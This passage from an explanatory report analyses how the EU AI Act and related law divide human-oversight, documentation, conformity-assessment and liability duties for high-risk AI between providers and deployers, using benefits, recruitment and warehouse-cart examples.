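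The same duty applies to private companies that provide public services and to deployers of tools for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't apply to AI in critical infrastructure, so the operator of the water network doesn't have to carry out such an assessment, even if it is publicly owned.

### Whether deployers have to follow the provider's measures

The AI Act does not explicitly require deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify, and Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities. A city could therefore argue that the provider's measures are only recommendations, and that it may check a monthly sample of refusals instead of approving each one.

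This argument is weak. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with its instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the oversight measures. The freedom in paragraph 3 is also for the purpose of "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The city can thus decide which officials review refusals and when they work, but not whether anyone reviews the refusals. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) also lists implementing oversight measures among the deployer's tasks.

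However, the duty covers only what is in the instructions. If they require "regular supervision", almost any routine will comply. Article 26(1) doesn't bind the deployer to a condition that appears only in the provider's technical documentation, since the deployer may never see it.

### Limits on sites, users, hours and cases

A provider can also restrict the conditions of use, which reduces what the overseer has to handle. Restrictions written only in the instructions are easy to ignore, so the provider should build them into the system where it can.

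| Restriction | Example | How to build it in |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The cart uses only aisles closed to pedestrians | The cart refuses routes outside its map |
| Users | Only trained radiologists open the brain scan results | Personal accounts that require a training record |
| Hours | The cart runs only at night | A timer, combined with a contact on the hall door |
| Cases | The benefits tool doesn't handle claims from the self-employed | The software sends these claims straight to an official |

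Each restriction needs its own check. If radiologists share a password, the account no longer shows who read the scan. If a warehouse changes its layout, the cart may follow an outdated map into an aisle that is now open to pedestrians.

Introducing the tool in stages limits the harm from unforeseen problems. The benefits office could first run it alongside officials without letting it affect decisions, then have officials approve every decision, and later let the tool grant clear claims by itself. The provider and the city should agree beforehand on the results that justify each step. Otherwise, the office may move to the next stage because it has a backlog.

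Such trials reveal common problems but provide little evidence about rare ones. Suppose a warehouse starts with five carts, which run for 5,000 hours in total over three months without a dangerous failure. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is below about one failure per 1,670 hours. Performance level d allows no more than one per million hours, a limit about 600 times stricter. The trial therefore can't show that the stop function is reliable enough, though it may show that the alerts confuse the supervisor.

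A staged introduction also cannot replace work that should be done before sale, because a high-risk system must comply from the start. A provider that wants to learn earlier can test in real-world conditions under the AI Act's rules, which the Omnibus extended to AI in Section A products such as medical devices. For machinery, such tests depend on a Member State choosing to adopt a framework for them. The provider should also include later stages in its first conformity assessment. If it drops the approval step two years later and that assessment didn't cover the change, it may need a new one.

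### What the draft standard covers

Clause 5.4 of prEN 18229-3, the draft standard on human oversight, covers measures that deployers implement. DIN's contents list includes headings for the conditions and documentation of such measures, "Limitations on residual risk" and specifications for notifications, but it does not include the requirements under those headings.

The heading on residual risk allows at least two readings. The standard might set a ceiling on the risk that a provider may leave to deployers' measures. In that case, a cart manufacturer that followed the standard couldn't rely on a warehouse supervisor to prevent crushing injuries. Or the standard might only require the provider to state how much risk remains, which would let the manufacturer rely more on the supervisor. Under both readings, feasible design measures would still come first.

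"Deployer-implemented notifications" could refer to alerts that depend on the customer's equipment. If the benefits tool sends urgent alerts through the city's email system, they may end up in a spam folder. A careful provider would specify the channel, the longest acceptable delay and what the tool does if nobody responds. The draft also has separate headings for what belongs in the instructions and what belongs in the technical documentation.

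### Why providers leave work to their customers

A safety device adds to the provider's costs, while the deployer pays the overseer's wages. Suppose a warehouse wants 20 carts, and scanners cost €2,000 per cart, a one-time total of €40,000. A supervisor for one shift might cost €40,000 every year, or €200,000 over five years, so the warehouse would save money by buying the scanners. But a manufacturer that leaves them out can quote a price €40,000 lower, and a buyer may not notice the staffing requirement until the carts arrive.

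The order of measures should prevent this, since it puts design before supervision. Clear instructions also help by showing buyers what the cheaper product will cost to run. Buyers will be able to compare instructions in advance for most stand-alone high-risk systems, because providers must enter them in a public EU database. The main exceptions are systems for law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. Providers and deployers that breach their main duties also risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover each, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

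Informed buyers protect their own interests better than other people's. The city might buy a tool that needs only one reviewer, because the families wrongly refused are not parties to the contract. Deployers can also save money by neglecting measures they agreed to. The provider can make such neglect harder by having the software record how long each review takes and stop issuing refusals when reviews become too short.

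### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

The division is harder when the provider didn't build the underlying model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents guiding questions for this situation, developed with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The questions turn the AI Act's design and documentation requirements into points a provider can check while developing a recruitment tool. In the paper's scenario, the tool uses another company's general-purpose model without further training.

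Their recruitment process has five stages, which help show where a recruiter could lose control. The questions in this table are examples for human oversight, not quotations from the toolkit.

| Stage | What happens | A question for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The tool extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions | Can the recruiter see the original CV and correct a missing qualification? |
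| Representation | It turns these facts into numbers that it can compare | Do the instructions explain which kinds of experience it represents poorly? |
| Scoring | It rates how well each applicant matches the job | Does the recruiter know whether 81 is meaningfully better than 79? |
| Shortlisting | It ranks the applicants | Can the recruiter promote someone from the bottom of the list? |
| Final decision | Human resources staff choose | Do they have time to look beyond the shortlist, and authority to reject it? |

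An error at the first stage can make all the later checks useless. If the tool misses a nursing diploma because the CV has two columns, the applicant gets a low score, and the recruiter who makes the final decision may see only a summary without the diploma.

Punzi and colleagues also point out that the tool's provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer then receives incomplete information and may struggle to oversee the tool. For example, the developer might update the model so that the same CV gets a different score. The provider's tests with recruiters would then apply only to the old version.

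Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. The Omnibus explicitly added suppliers of AI models to this rule and made breaches subject to fines. The agreement should at least give the provider advance notice of updates and access to the old version while it repeats its tests. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough when several companies share responsibility for an AI agent. Their doubt seems justified where the developer can't predict how its model will behave in someone else's product.

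### Who assesses the choice before sale

The provider must document its reasoning so that others can examine it. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, the technical documentation must include an assessment of the human oversight measures needed and the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions. It must also explain trade-offs between technical solutions, describe the risk management system and include signed and dated test reports. For the benefits tool, the file should therefore show why the company chose approval over sampling, how it measured the detection rate and why it accepts three wrong refusals a day. The provider must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years.

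Who assesses this file depends on the product.

| Product | Assessment before sale |
|---|---|
| Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment, education or benefits | The provider alone |
| Biometric systems | The provider may assess itself if it fully applies the harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| High-risk AI in medical devices and other Section A products | The procedure in the product law, often with a notified body |
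| Machinery safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour | A notified body |

In a self-assessment, nobody outside the provider has to review the documentation. The provider itself confirms that its quality management system complies, checks its documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring after sale match that documentation.

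Under the AI Act, a notified body examines the provider's documentation and can require more evidence or tests. It carries out its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. For instance, it could reject a test of the brain scan program that included only senior radiologists if junior doctors will use the program at night. It can refuse a certificate, giving detailed reasons, and it periodically audits the provider's quality management system.

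No harmonised standard on human oversight exists yet, so providers of biometric systems couldn't currently use the self-assessment route. Notified bodies for products such as medical devices also need time to prepare. Those already working under the product laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties for products begin.

The Machinery Regulation's independent assessment rule also covers learning systems built into a machine, and it applies even if the manufacturer follows every relevant standard. But the rule depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is unsettled. A cart whose vision model stopped learning before sale could need an independent assessment under one interpretation but not the other.

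### Checks and new data after sale

For self-assessed systems, a market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to examine the choice of oversight measures. It can demand the documentation and the data sets used to develop the system, but it can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other tests have proved insufficient. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. Under Article 82, the authority can also order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, so following a standard isn't a complete defence.

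Anyone can complain to the authority, including a family that lost its rent support. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them, which gives people a reason to ask questions. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request the documentation and, if that is insufficient, ask the authority to organise tests.

Two authorities may have to examine the same oversight arrangement. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This responsibility normally covers the provider, not its customers. If such a company sells a CV-ranking tool, the AI Office checks whether the recruiter can override it, while a national authority checks whether the employer gave the recruiter enough time to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues warn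 that this split could delay action on AI agents, and that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise.

Authorities have not yet enforced Article 14 because the high-risk duties haven't begun, so it is unclear how strictly they will judge oversight measures. Systems from before the start date are generally exempt if they remain unchanged, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

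The provider itself must keep checking its choice. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Suppose an audit at the benefits office shows that officials now catch only four of the ten wrong refusals each day, so that six families a day lose support they are entitled to, twice as many as the provider accepted. The provider then has to reopen the risk assessment and perhaps change the screen, exclude some types of claim or give officials more time. If the system no longer complies, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

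This depends on data that the city holds, so the contract should specify what the city will share. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If an appeal against a refusal usually takes nine months, six months isn't long enough, because the record of the official's review could be deleted before anyone discovers a mistake. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

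Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. The provider generally has 15 days to report one, but only 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, so the provider may have to report discrimination by a CV tool even if nobody was injured.

### What a court can examine

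If a cart injures someone, a court can examine the manufacturer's choice too. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it explicitly covers AI and other software (Covington, 2025). Member States must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction to the text means that it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, not after 9 December as first published, so it covers a cart first sold on 9 December.

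The injured worker has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. The worker's lawyer could ask for the risk assessment and the results of tests with supervisors. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that manufacturers can rebut these presumptions. A manufacturer will find that easier if its file explains why a scanner wasn't feasible than if the only entry is "supervisor present" with no reasons given.

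The Directive also makes it riskier for manufacturers to leave protective measures to their customers. If a defect in the cart and the warehouse's failure to staff the control room both contributed to the accident, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the worker. It may try to recover part of the compensation from the warehouse in a separate dispute under national law.

Rejected job applicants gain much less from the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but discrimination alone doesn't give rise to a claim. An applicant would have to rely mainly on discrimination law. A court can examine the same documents in such a case, but the claim is usually against the employer.

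National laws were far from ready in late summer 2026, when Reed Smith reviewed all 27 countries:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Twelve countries, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia furthest along |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

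Some of these countries may have adopted their laws since. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

The national laws will also differ. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but Finland will continue to exclude this defence. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) expects court decisions to take some time to clarify the new rules, because the rules cover only newly sold products.

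### Whether companies should judge their own risk

In the benefits example, the company that profits from the tool decided that wrongly refusing three families a day was acceptable. Neither the families nor an independent assessor had a say. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that broad discretion for providers, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents.

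Defenders of self-assessment reply that a manufacturer knows its product best. An outside assessor who spends two weeks with the benefits tool may miss a weakness that its engineers have known about for a year. The company must also document its reasons, which an authority can later use against it, and sign a declaration that makes it responsible for compliance. Independent assessment would take time and money, and notified bodies would need many more experts to examine every recruitment and education tool.

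The reply is convincing about finding hazards but much less so about deciding which ones to accept. Engineers may know best how often the tool is wrong, but that doesn't make them better judges of how many families should lose their rent support. They also know less about the tool when another company built the model, as the recruitment example shows. Documentation helps only if someone reads it, and an authority may have no reason to open the file for a self-assessed system until a problem becomes visible.

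Some types of harm are also harder to notice than others. An injured warehouse worker knows that an accident happened, but an applicant whom a CV tool ranked 140th may never suspect an error, so complaints are a poor way to discover it. Yet providers assess recruitment tools themselves, while a notified body usually assesses medical software.

A notified body must be independent of the provider, and it would give a second judgement on the file before any family loses its support. Some conflict of interest would remain, because the provider chooses the body and pays its fees. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to recruitment, benefits and other stand-alone systems through a delegated act. Before doing so, it has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.
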